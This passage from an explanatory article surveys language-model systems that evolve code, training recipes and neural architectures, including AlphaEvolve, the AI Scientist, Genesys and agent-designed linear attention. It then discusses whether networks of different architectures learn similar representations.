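4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program, starting with cheap tests so that poor programs never reach the expensive ones.
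5. The new program joins the database, and the loop starts again.

Selection happens in the first step and favors high-scoring programs. To protect variety, the database also draws on two evolutionary methods. One keeps the best program of each of many kinds, and the other lets several populations develop separately.

AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to score a single program, which is enough to train a small network. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, was limited to 20 minutes per program. It edited one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands.

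People still guide much of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### Edits from a model that has read human code

Older evolutionary searches, such as AutoML-Zero, change programs at random and waste many trials. A language model wastes far fewer because it has learned from a huge amount of working code.

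Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the program trains an image classifier. The language model increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, with the explanation that "AdamW is generally a better choice than Adam". Many engineers would have suggested the same changes. A random mutation would almost never produce six matching blocks in one step, but it could produce something that no engineer would suggest. The knowledge that makes a language model efficient therefore also biases its suggestions towards known ideas.

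Even so, a long series of familiar edits can lead to something new, as one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results shows. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the textbook method, and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for better methods. It rewrote the program's optimizer, starting values and loss, which are much like the parts of a training recipe.

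One of its edits again replaced Adam with AdamW. Others added random noise, some of which faded over time, and a penalty for values that weren't whole or half numbers. These changes took 15 rounds of mutation. Engineers would recognise most of them, but the search found a previously unknown method with 48 multiplications, which works on complex numbers and can be repeated on larger grids.

Novikov and colleagues also tested three limited versions of AlphaEvolve. One had no evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time, one could change only the loss, and one used only a small language model. All three did clearly worse than the full system. AlphaEvolve's results therefore depend on building on earlier edits as well as on what the language model learned in training.

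### Faster training of the same network

AlphaEvolve's best-known contributions to AI development save computing time. Novikov and colleagues report these:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| How Gemini's training splits up large matrix multiplications | This operation ran 23% faster on average, and training took 1% less time |
| How Google's data centres assign jobs to machines | 0.7% of the company's computing resources became usable again |
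| Low-level code for a transformer's attention | The code ran 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | The circuit lost some unnecessary bits and kept its function |

None of these directly changes what a network learns. In the first, AlphaEvolve was free to change only a rule for choosing the size of the tiles, the smaller pieces into which a chip divides a matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products. If the sum has four terms and each tile covers two of them, the chip calculates

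$$c = (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + (a_3b_3 + a_4b_4)$$

A different tile size would group the terms differently but give the same total, apart from tiny rounding differences. The best size depends on the chip's memory and the shapes of the matrices, among other things. AlphaEvolve found its new rule through days of automated experiments, while engineers would have needed months.

The rule for assigning jobs is short enough to write out. If a job would use a share $c$ of a machine's free processing capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

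$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, it would use half of each, for a score of −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, it would use half of the processors but only a tenth of the memory, for a score of −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine because the second would have a lot of memory left and few processors to use it.

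DeepMind chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it. Where engineers prefer readable designs, a good score is not enough to get a strange design into production.

Later designs may be less familiar. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on the system's first year, chief scientist Jeff Dean calls a chip circuit the system designed "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next AI chips. The circuit's design is unfamiliar, but the networks that run on it will learn the same things if it gives the same outputs as the circuit it replaced.

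Some newer applications probably do affect what a model learns. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and also got a better model. In another project, AlphaEvolve improved a network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising how often it found workable plans from 14% to over 88%. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the edits behind either result, so we can't tell whether they were unusual. More examples should follow, since Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

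### Rewriting how game players learn

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to modify learning algorithms. One of their starting points was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for games with hidden information, such as poker. In CFR, a program plays against itself for many rounds. After each round, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This difference is the action's regret, and the program adds it to a running total for that action. In the next round, it plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies it used across the rounds.

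AlphaEvolve could rewrite three pieces of code, which updated the totals, turned them into a strategy, and averaged the strategies. The framework of self-play and regret stayed fixed. The score was exploitability on four small games, meaning how much players could gain by switching to the best possible reply.

The winning algorithm was VAD-CFR. On 18 games, 14 of which had played no part in the search, it always ranked among the top three when compared with human-designed methods, and it had the lowest exploitability on 15. Li and colleagues then removed its features one at a time and found that three of them did most of the work:

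- It leaves the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average.
- It forgets negative regrets quickly.
- It anticipates the next round's regrets.

Similar ideas already existed. For example, the second feature multiplies each running total, before adding round $t$'s regret, by

$$d_t = \frac{t^k}{t^k + 1}$$

with $k = 1.5$ for positive totals and $k = -0.1$ for negative ones. By round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value from one round to the next and a negative total keeps about 39%. Discounted CFR, a human-designed method from 2019, uses the same formula, usually with exponents of 1.5 and 0, so its negative totals keep 50%. The prediction step likewise resembles an existing method called Predictive CFR+.

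When Li and colleagues kept only the three main features, exploitability was typically about six times as high as with the full algorithm on the four training games, but about a quarter lower on the test games. The more elaborate parts had mostly adapted to the training games. People who judge evolved code by how odd it looks may therefore be judging parts that contribute little outside the training tasks.

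The second starting point was a method that builds a population of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the old ones. AlphaEvolve wrote one rule for choosing the mixture during training and a different one for the final evaluation. A simpler algorithm with a single rule did slightly better on the test games. Its main step, comparing each strategy's payoff with the population's average, is familiar from evolutionary game theory.

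These edits change how a player learns, but the goal is still an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching. A better algorithm gets closer to one. But some games have several equilibria, so two players with the same exploitability might play quite differently. Each algorithm came from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and another run might have found different features.

### A loss for learning from preferences

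Many language models go through a stage of training on pairs of answers, in which one answer of each pair is marked as better. The developers need a loss that makes the model more likely to give the better one. A common choice is

$$L = -\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

where $z$ measures how far training has raised the better answer's probability compared with the worse one's, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked a language model to write new losses as code and showed it how well its earlier ones had worked.

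In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), the search could replace only the log-sigmoid function in this formula, while the pairs of answers and the meaning of $z$ stayed the same. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends the usual logistic loss with an exponential one, $e^{-z}$. The logistic and exponential losses are almost equal when the model clearly favours the better answer (0.13 and 0.14 at $z = 2$), but the exponential loss is much larger when the model favours the worse one (7.4 against 2.1 at $z = -2$).

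The blend was new, though both of its ingredients are in textbooks. DiscoPOP performed at least as well as the best existing losses and carried over to tasks outside the search. Of the changes in this section, it probably comes closest to affecting a model's goals, because preference training shapes which answers the model tends to give. But the search could change only how strongly the training responds to each pair of answers, not which answer counts as better.

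### Five-minute experiments

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, built a very simple automated researcher called autoresearch. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes its loop. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs the script for five minutes on one GPU, and checks how well the model predicts held-out text. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise restores the old script. At most 96 such runs fit into an eight-hour night.

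The agent may change the architecture, the learning rule and the schedule, which make up most of the training recipe, but not the data or the scoring. This is far more freedom than architecture search usually gives. But an edit is kept only if it helps immediately, so a change that works only together with a second one is lost unless the agent makes both at once. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can go back to a weaker program in its database and build on it.

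Five minutes of training is also a very short proxy task, so the search would keep a design, however strange, only if it learned fast at the start. Larger networks are at a further disadvantage because they process less text in that time.

In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) criticise autoresearch for confining the agent to one piece of code in a prepared environment. Their system starts from a published AI paper. Eight agents find its code and data, get the code running, reproduce the result and then try to beat it. They succeeded for 105 papers. On average, they took about five hours per paper and improved the result by nearly 10%.

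One of the agents checks for invalid gains, such as those from test data that have leaked into training. Some of the improvements went beyond tuning and changed the architecture or the algorithm. But each search began at the best method that people had published, so many of the results are likely to be close relatives of human designs. (Agents have also designed architectures from further away, as the next section describes.)

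### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, writes whole research papers about machine learning. Jeff Clune, who made the case for AI-generating algorithms, is one of its creators. The first version extended code that people had supplied, at a cost of about $15 a paper, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024). A later version writes its own code from scratch. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, describe how it works:

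1. **Ideas.** Given a broad topic, a language model writes research proposals. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** The system builds a first working version, tunes it, carries out the main experiments and then removes parts to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel, and a language model chooses the most promising one to continue from.
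3. **Writing.** The system fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using its notes and graphs, and looks up papers to cite.
4. **Review.** An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. On papers from 2025, which its language model can't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy in predicting real conference decisions was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier experiment on how consistent they are.

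In one run, the system tested whether making some weights learn more slowly would stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour. It ran the tests first on coloured handwritten digits, then on celebrity faces and photos of birds, all standard data sets for this well-known problem.

To test the system, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which. One AI paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough to pass the first round of review. Its average of 6.33 was higher than that of 55% of the papers by humans, according to Sakana AI. The other two AI papers did not pass. The researchers then withdrew the paper that passed, as they had planned.

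The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference accepted 32%. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising ideas and results at each stage, though they didn't edit the papers. The accepted paper suited a workshop on methods that fail because it reported a negative result, not a better AI design. The system ran on models from 2025, and its papers had improved with each generation of models, so today's models would presumably produce better ones.

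The later AI Scientist has the most freedom of the systems in this section, since it chooses the question as well as the method. It also relies the most on language models for judging, including which experiments look promising, and they may rate work more highly if it resembles good human research. AlphaEvolve's scorer doesn't penalize unfamiliar programs, because it measures only performance, such as how fast a program runs or how well it plays.

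The literature search has a small effect in the opposite direction. It rejects ideas that closely match an existing paper, so an untried combination of two well-known methods could easily pass. The earlier version also rated its own ideas for novelty from 1 to 10, but a language model's ratings of its own ideas are weak evidence that they are new. Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

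### What the edits consist of

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied what such systems do between the first program and the last. They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with five language models, on mathematical problems and programming contests. They measured changes to code, which is a narrower subject than the originality of a machine's research ideas.

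The most common edit was changing a number. Edits that restructured the program were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run. The language models had no record of the code they had deleted, so they kept returning to it.

On the mathematical problems, much of the later progress came from tuning numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and used a conventional search to adjust only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program the language model produced by the end of the run.

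They also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score during a run, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. Much of the improvement is therefore repeatable, and two runs could end with programs that look different but work in much the same way.

The tendency to tune and repeat may come partly from how these systems select programs. AutoML-Zero also rediscovered gradient descent, using random mutations that drew on no human code. A search may return to known ideas because of its language model's training, or because those ideas work.

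## What architectures have language-model agents designed?

Language-model agents can write a network's layers as code, but most of the architectures they designed in 2025 and 2026 either rearrange known parts or modify one of them. The closest thing to a new kind of part comes from an experiment in which an agent adds small programs to a network while the network is training.

### Known blocks in a new order

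In May 2026, Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta described two systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. They gave AIRA-Compose's 11 agents 24 hours to arrange attention, feed-forward (MLP) and Mamba (state-space) blocks. The agents tested their arrangements on networks with millions of weights, and the best were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

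The result was 14 architectures in two families. The AIRAformers are built from transformer parts, and the AIRAhybrids add Mamba. An ordinary transformer alternates attention and feed-forward layers. A hypothetical stack with two attention layers followed by three feed-forward layers would look odd to an engineer, even though each layer would be standard.

At 1 billion weights, the new architectures consistently beat both Meta's human-designed Llama 3.2 and the designs found by an earlier search called Composer. The best transformer improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and the best hybrid by 3.8%. Some also gained more from added scale. By the team's measure, one transformer scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and one hybrid scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia.

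So the tiny proxy models were a good enough guide here, but the test was fairly easy because people had already shown that all three kinds of block work in large models. AIRA-Compose rearranges known parts, much like the fixed-menu searches, but uses agents instead of a conventional algorithm.

AIRA-Design gave its 20 agents more freedom and asked them to write new attention mechanisms for long inputs. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long sequences, the agents' designs didn't beat the best results from human designs, but came within 2.3% at matching documents and 2.6% at classifying texts.

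The agents did better at writing training scripts under a fixed time limit, in the style of Karpathy's autoresearch. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, beating the best published score. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. This may mean that agents find it harder to invent a mechanism than to improve a script. But the autoresearch score may just have been easier to beat, because people have worked on autoresearch for months and on the Long Range Arena for years.

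I would call AIRA-Design's mechanisms variants of a known part, since the instructions named the part.

### A thousand designs for one block

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, NeurIPS 2025) presented Genesys, a system in which agents design the block of a language model. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of these blocks. The agents can write almost any program for the block if it returns lists of the same size as those it received, but the program must pass automatic checks. It must be differentiable, so that gradient descent can train it, and causal, so that the output for a word depends only on that word and earlier ones. Other checks cover numerical stability and efficiency.

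The system stores each block as a tree of smaller units. The block of a GPT model, for instance, has an attention unit as one of its branches. New designs come from old ones:

1. A designer agent picks an earlier design from the store.
2. It looks for ideas in a library of 297 papers on language models, or on the web, and proposes a change to some of the units.
3. Other agents criticise the proposal.
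4. If the proposal survives, an agent writes the code and the checks run.
5. A verifier agent chooses which designs to train, starting at 14 million weights and going up to 350 million, with fewer designs at each size.

A design's fitness is its average performance over $M$ tests and $K$ model sizes:

$$F(B) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$$

Here $B$ is the block's program, $D_i$ is a test and $S_j$ is a model size.

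Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. The best ones beat comparable transformer and Mamba-2 models on six of nine common tests, though at 350 million weights, which is small for a language model.

Cheng and colleagues found that their method raised the rate of successful designs by about 86 percentage points over the usual approach, prompting a model directly. Direct prompting can therefore have worked at most about 14% of the time, and an agent gains little from being free to write any block if its blocks rarely run.

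But changing a few units at a time also keeps each design close to its parent, so reaching a design far from the starting ones takes many generations of edits. The fitness formula rewards only performance, not distance from the starting designs, so even a thousand designs can all be closely related. Genesys mostly produces variants and recombinations of known parts, although its space of possible programs is far larger.

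### How linear attention remembers

The clearest example of an agent-designed mechanism is a new form of linear attention. Linear attention saves computation on long texts by keeping a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers $S$, instead of going back to every earlier word. For each word the network calculates a key $k$ (where to store something), a value $v$ (what to store) and a query $q$ (what to look up). The simplest version adds each new pair to the memory and reads it back by multiplication:

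$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The trouble is that the grid fills up, and pairs with similar keys blur together. DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement, first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and stores only the error:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t\left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

If the memory returns 7 where the value is 10, DeltaNet adds a correction of 3. This is the same calculation as one step of gradient descent on the squared error, but it happens as the network processes its input rather than during training.

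People then made a series of changes to DeltaNet and its relatives:

| Design | What it added |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Old contents of the memory fade at a rate the network controls |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Different channels of the memory fade at different rates |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2) | Separate controls for erasing and writing, channel by channel |
| Parallax | A constant term, like the intercept of a straight line |

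### Context-First DeltaNet

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set 16 agents to improve on GDN2. The agents could change how the memory stores, updates and retrieves information, but not the network's depth, width or feed-forward layers. A new design could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory, a single list of numbers $m$. The grid's answer depends on the query, while $m$ contributes the same amount to every query. If the grid is like the slope of a line, $m$ is like its intercept. Without the gates and a few other details, the update is

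$$\delta_t = v_t - \left(S_{t-1}^\top a_t + c\,m_{t-1}\right), \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + c\,\delta_t$$

$$\delta_t^{\text{rem}} = v_t - \left(S_{t-1}^\top a_t + c\,m_t\right), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + a_t\left(\delta_t^{\text{rem}}\right)^\top$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{1-c^2}\,k_t$ is a slightly shrunken key and $c$ sets the weight of the new memory. The two memories predict the value together, and $\delta_t$ is their joint error. The list $m$ corrects its share of the error first. The grid then corrects what remains.

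Suppose both memories are empty, the key is 1, the value is 10 and $c^2$ is 1/8, about the largest value the design allows. The list corrects an eighth of the error, or 1.25. The grid then corrects seven eighths of the remaining 8.75, or about 7.66. If the grid went first, it would correct 8.75, leaving 1.25. The list would then correct an eighth of that, or about 0.16, so the list learns eight times as much when it goes first.

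Even in the right order, the list corrects only a small part of each error. In the full design, that share is less than 1% at the start of training, and the list's limits keep it below about 16% at any point. The list matters more than you would expect from these percentages because its contents don't fade, unlike the grid's.

CFDN also learns a reference point from which the grid measures keys and queries, and this point determines what the list $m$ comes to represent. The two corrections can be merged into a single update of one slightly larger grid, so CFDN is still a variant of DeltaNet. Its constant term has a precedent in Parallax, and its least familiar feature is the order of the two corrections.

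### How the team found it

All 16 agents were copies of GPT-6 Astra, but each had a different profile of about 2,000 words on a field such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or dynamical systems. Each agent also kept private notes from one turn to the next, and all could read a shared record of proposals and results.

After every agent had taken one turn, the system gave the next turn to the agent with the highest score:

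$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is agent $i$'s average improvement on the team's best design, $N_i$ is the number of turns that agent has had, and $N$ is the team's total. Recent turns count for more. After 40 turns in total, an agent with one turn gets a bonus of 0.48 and an agent with four gets 0.24, so one failure doesn't rule an agent out.

CFDN took several steps:

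1. An agent with a linear-attention profile added the list $m$ to GDN2, following Parallax.
2. Another agent made the reference point learnable.
3. An agent with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections to allow for the shifted reference point.
4. The next version updated the grid before the list. It predicted text better but did worse at common-sense questions and retrieval.
5. An agent whose profile covered predictive representations saw this trade-off and reversed the order.

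The fourth step was a partial failure, and the agents could learn from it because the shared record preserved it.

Liu and colleagues repeated the search without the profiles. The best design scored 0.54 on their combined measure, on which GDN2 scores 0 and CFDN 1.04. The search found that design on turn 22 of 80, whereas the full team of agents found CFDN on turn 68. Agents without private notes reached 0.56, and agents that took turns in a fixed order reached 0.76. Each condition had only one run, so some of these gaps may be luck, but they suggest that copies of one model tend to get stuck on similar ideas, and that giving them different things to read is an easy way to make their ideas more varied.

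### Better on average, with one odd failure

The table compares CFDN with GDN2 at the size used in the search and at a larger size. The researchers gave both designs the same amount of computation.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
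| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN had a better average than GDN2 and two older designs in every category, including retrieval from real documents. Some margins were under one percentage point, and each model was trained with a single random seed.

During the search, CFDN had scored 50.0% at finding planted facts, against 28.9% for GDN2. That quicker test gave the model the first piece of the answer and checked whether it could continue. In the full test, the model had to write the whole answer. On the easiest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), CFDN scored 98% in the quick test and 1% in the full one, while GDN2 scored 25% and 19%. The small CFDN apparently failed the full test because it couldn't begin the answer.

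The problem disappeared at 1.3 billion weights, where CFDN scored 99.6% on that task. But it shows that a search can select a design partly for a quirk of its proxy task. The agents also found a different design when candidates were scored only on text prediction. It had much lower perplexity on one of the two text benchmarks but did worse on common sense and retrieval.

### One agent over ten weeks

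Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a lone agent through about 100 experiments in which it kept only its successes. They found that it searched differently from a team with a shared record, which can return to a failed idea.

The agent had to improve an unusual vision transformer. Vision transformers normally use attention to compare different places in an image, but this one could use it only to compare channels, the features that a network calculates across the whole image. It had to use convolutions to combine information from different places. Most published tricks are for the usual kind of attention, so the agent had no ready-made recipe. As in autoresearch, the agent tried one change at a time and kept it only if the result improved.

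The agent made large gains at first, then ran dozens of experiments that achieved little, then began to improve again. A single early idea accounted for about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. Progress resumed when the researchers let the agent search the literature and change more of the code, using the same language model. Because several things changed at once, it isn't clear which of them helped.

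The agent preferred small, safe changes. Safdar and Saadeldin blame this mainly on the rule for keeping changes, which rewards only immediate improvements. The agent was also more cautious after a bold idea failed, and tended to return to papers it already knew.

Later the researchers told the agent to propose bold structural ideas and listed five examples. It tried versions of all five. Its best design at the end of the project used low-rank attention, which compresses the comparison into fewer numbers. Low-rank factorisation was one of the listed examples. The final network was usable on ImageNet but performed worse than the best existing networks.

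The agent rediscovered several well-known results, but it departed from human practice once, by rejecting a standard design choice that did not suit channel attention. This is one run of one agent, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. But it suggests that agents may leave familiar designs more readily when the problem is unfamiliar.

### Programs added during training

In all these cases, a network keeps the same architecture throughout training. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company's account of early results, describes an agent that changes the architecture partway through. The agent examines the network's internal activity during training to work out what the network is failing to learn. It can then change the data, the objective, the learning rule or the architecture.

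It changes the architecture mainly by writing a small program and inserting it as a new layer, which the company calls a code layer. Gradient descent still trains the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer. The reasoning is that gradient descent often produces shortcuts that work only on the training data, while a program applies the same rule to every input. A network trained to sort lists of 8 and 16 items might fail on a list of 12, but a sorting program would sort all three.

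An ordinary gradient shows how to adjust a network's existing weights, but not where a new layer would help. While working on nanochat, a small open-source language model, the agent came up with a tool called the phantom gradient, which doubleAI describes as "a measure of unmet demands". The agent uses it to find where the network needs something that its existing layers don't provide, then ranks candidate programs by how well they meet that need and adds the best one.

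The largest reported gain is on CLRS-Text, a collection of classical algorithms written out as text. A transformer trained on it solved problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on most problems of the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

Part of this may come from what the agent already knew. Textbooks cover classical algorithms, and a language model can write many of them from memory. If a code layer contains most of the algorithm, the agent has given the network a solution more than a better way to learn. Code layers would be harder to write for qualities such as tone or humour, and doubleAI accepts that code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in large data sets.

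In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being modified. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads the model's internal activity. The company also found that adding layers during training had a different effect from including the same layers from the start. A search that tests only finished architectures would miss that kind of effect.

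doubleAI calls many of the code layers "alien". Its main example is a layer that calculates gradients for the network's internal representations during a single forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output, and uses them to correct the network's own activity. Normally a computer calculates gradients only in training, by working backwards from the loss after the forward pass has finished.

This is strange engineering, but the human-designed DeltaNet also corrects its memory by taking a gradient step as it reads. It is less familiar to apply the correction to the network's representations, in a layer written for the weaknesses of one particular network at one point in its training. Of the designs that agents have produced so far, code layers have the best claim to be a new kind of part. That doesn't settle whether the trained layers around them also work in unfamiliar ways.

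## Do networks of different architecture learn different things?

A network with a strange architecture may still learn ordinary things. Researchers test this by training networks of different architectures and comparing their internal activity, though so far mostly with architectures that people designed. Networks trained on similar text tend to represent the same inputs as similar to each other, even when one network uses attention and the other doesn't. The exact distances between these representations match much less closely, and information that is easy to read out of one network may be hard to find in another.

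### Two ways to compare representations

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether the inputs that one network represents as similar are also similar in the other. Comparing the networks unit by unit doesn't work well, because they can encode the same information in different coordinates.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives one score for a whole set of inputs. Write the first network's activity as a table $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the second network to get $Y$. Then

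$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The table $X^\top Y$ records how closely each unit in one network rises and falls with each unit in the other. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means "square every entry, add them up and take the square root", and the bottom of the fraction keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating a network's codes or stretching them all equally doesn't change the score. But *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that a high score doesn't identify which features two networks share.

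The other common measure looks only at nearest neighbours. For each of the $n$ inputs, list the $k$ inputs closest to it in each network and count how many appear in both lists. If input $i$ has $c_i$ shared neighbours, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{nk}$$

Suppose two networks each encode five words as a single number, and $k$ is 2.

| Word | Code in network 1 | Code in network 2 | Nearest two in network 1 | Nearest two in network 2 | Shared |
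|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | 20 | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | 7 | 24 | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 |
| bus | 9 | 26 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8, and the CKA score is 0.83. The second network groups the horse with the vehicles, a difference that appears only in the horse's row. The overlap is also less impressive than it sounds, because with $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, unrelated networks would share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, which is half of them here. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, they would share about 1%.

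### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. They collected many earlier examples of networks becoming more alike and added one of their own. As vision models trained on images and language models trained on text get larger, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways.

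If this is right, even a very strange architecture that works well should learn familiar representations. But the vision and language models in the later repeats of this test were all transformers. They differ much more in their training data than in their architecture, so the test is weak evidence about unusual architectures.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity scores can't establish what a model represents. They borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state is active whenever a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light, its activity alone doesn't settle whether it stands for dogs. They think this depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Two networks could therefore group their inputs the same way but use the groups for different things.

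### What remains after correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can also get higher similarity scores for two statistical reasons unrelated to what they learned. First, their layers are wider, and when a layer has many units compared with the number of inputs, even unrelated codes get a high CKA score. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper model has more chances to get a high score by luck.

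Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that a photo of a beach might be paired with a caption about a tractor. They repeated the whole comparison on hundreds of shuffled versions and found the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of them exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

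Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation was about 0.85 both before and after. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global map. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes performance as linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

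*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that local versus global is the wrong distinction. Neighbour overlap is local, but it also ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two properties, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the inputs in each model using the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. In the five-word example, both networks produce the chain cat–dog–horse–car–bus, so their links agree perfectly even though the gap between dog and horse is 2 in one network and 18 in the other.

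On the same kind of vision and language models, these links agreed more than chance would predict for all 204 pairs, and the agreement generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the test is. At $\tau=0.1$, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39. A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but their growth with model size also flattened out, for both neighbours and links. So capable models tend to agree that a terrier is more like a dachshund than like a teapot, without agreeing on how much more.

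### Transformers and Mamba

A better test for our purposes changes the architecture but keeps the text the same. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) does this with two small language models, the transformer Pythia and the state-space model Mamba. Both were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

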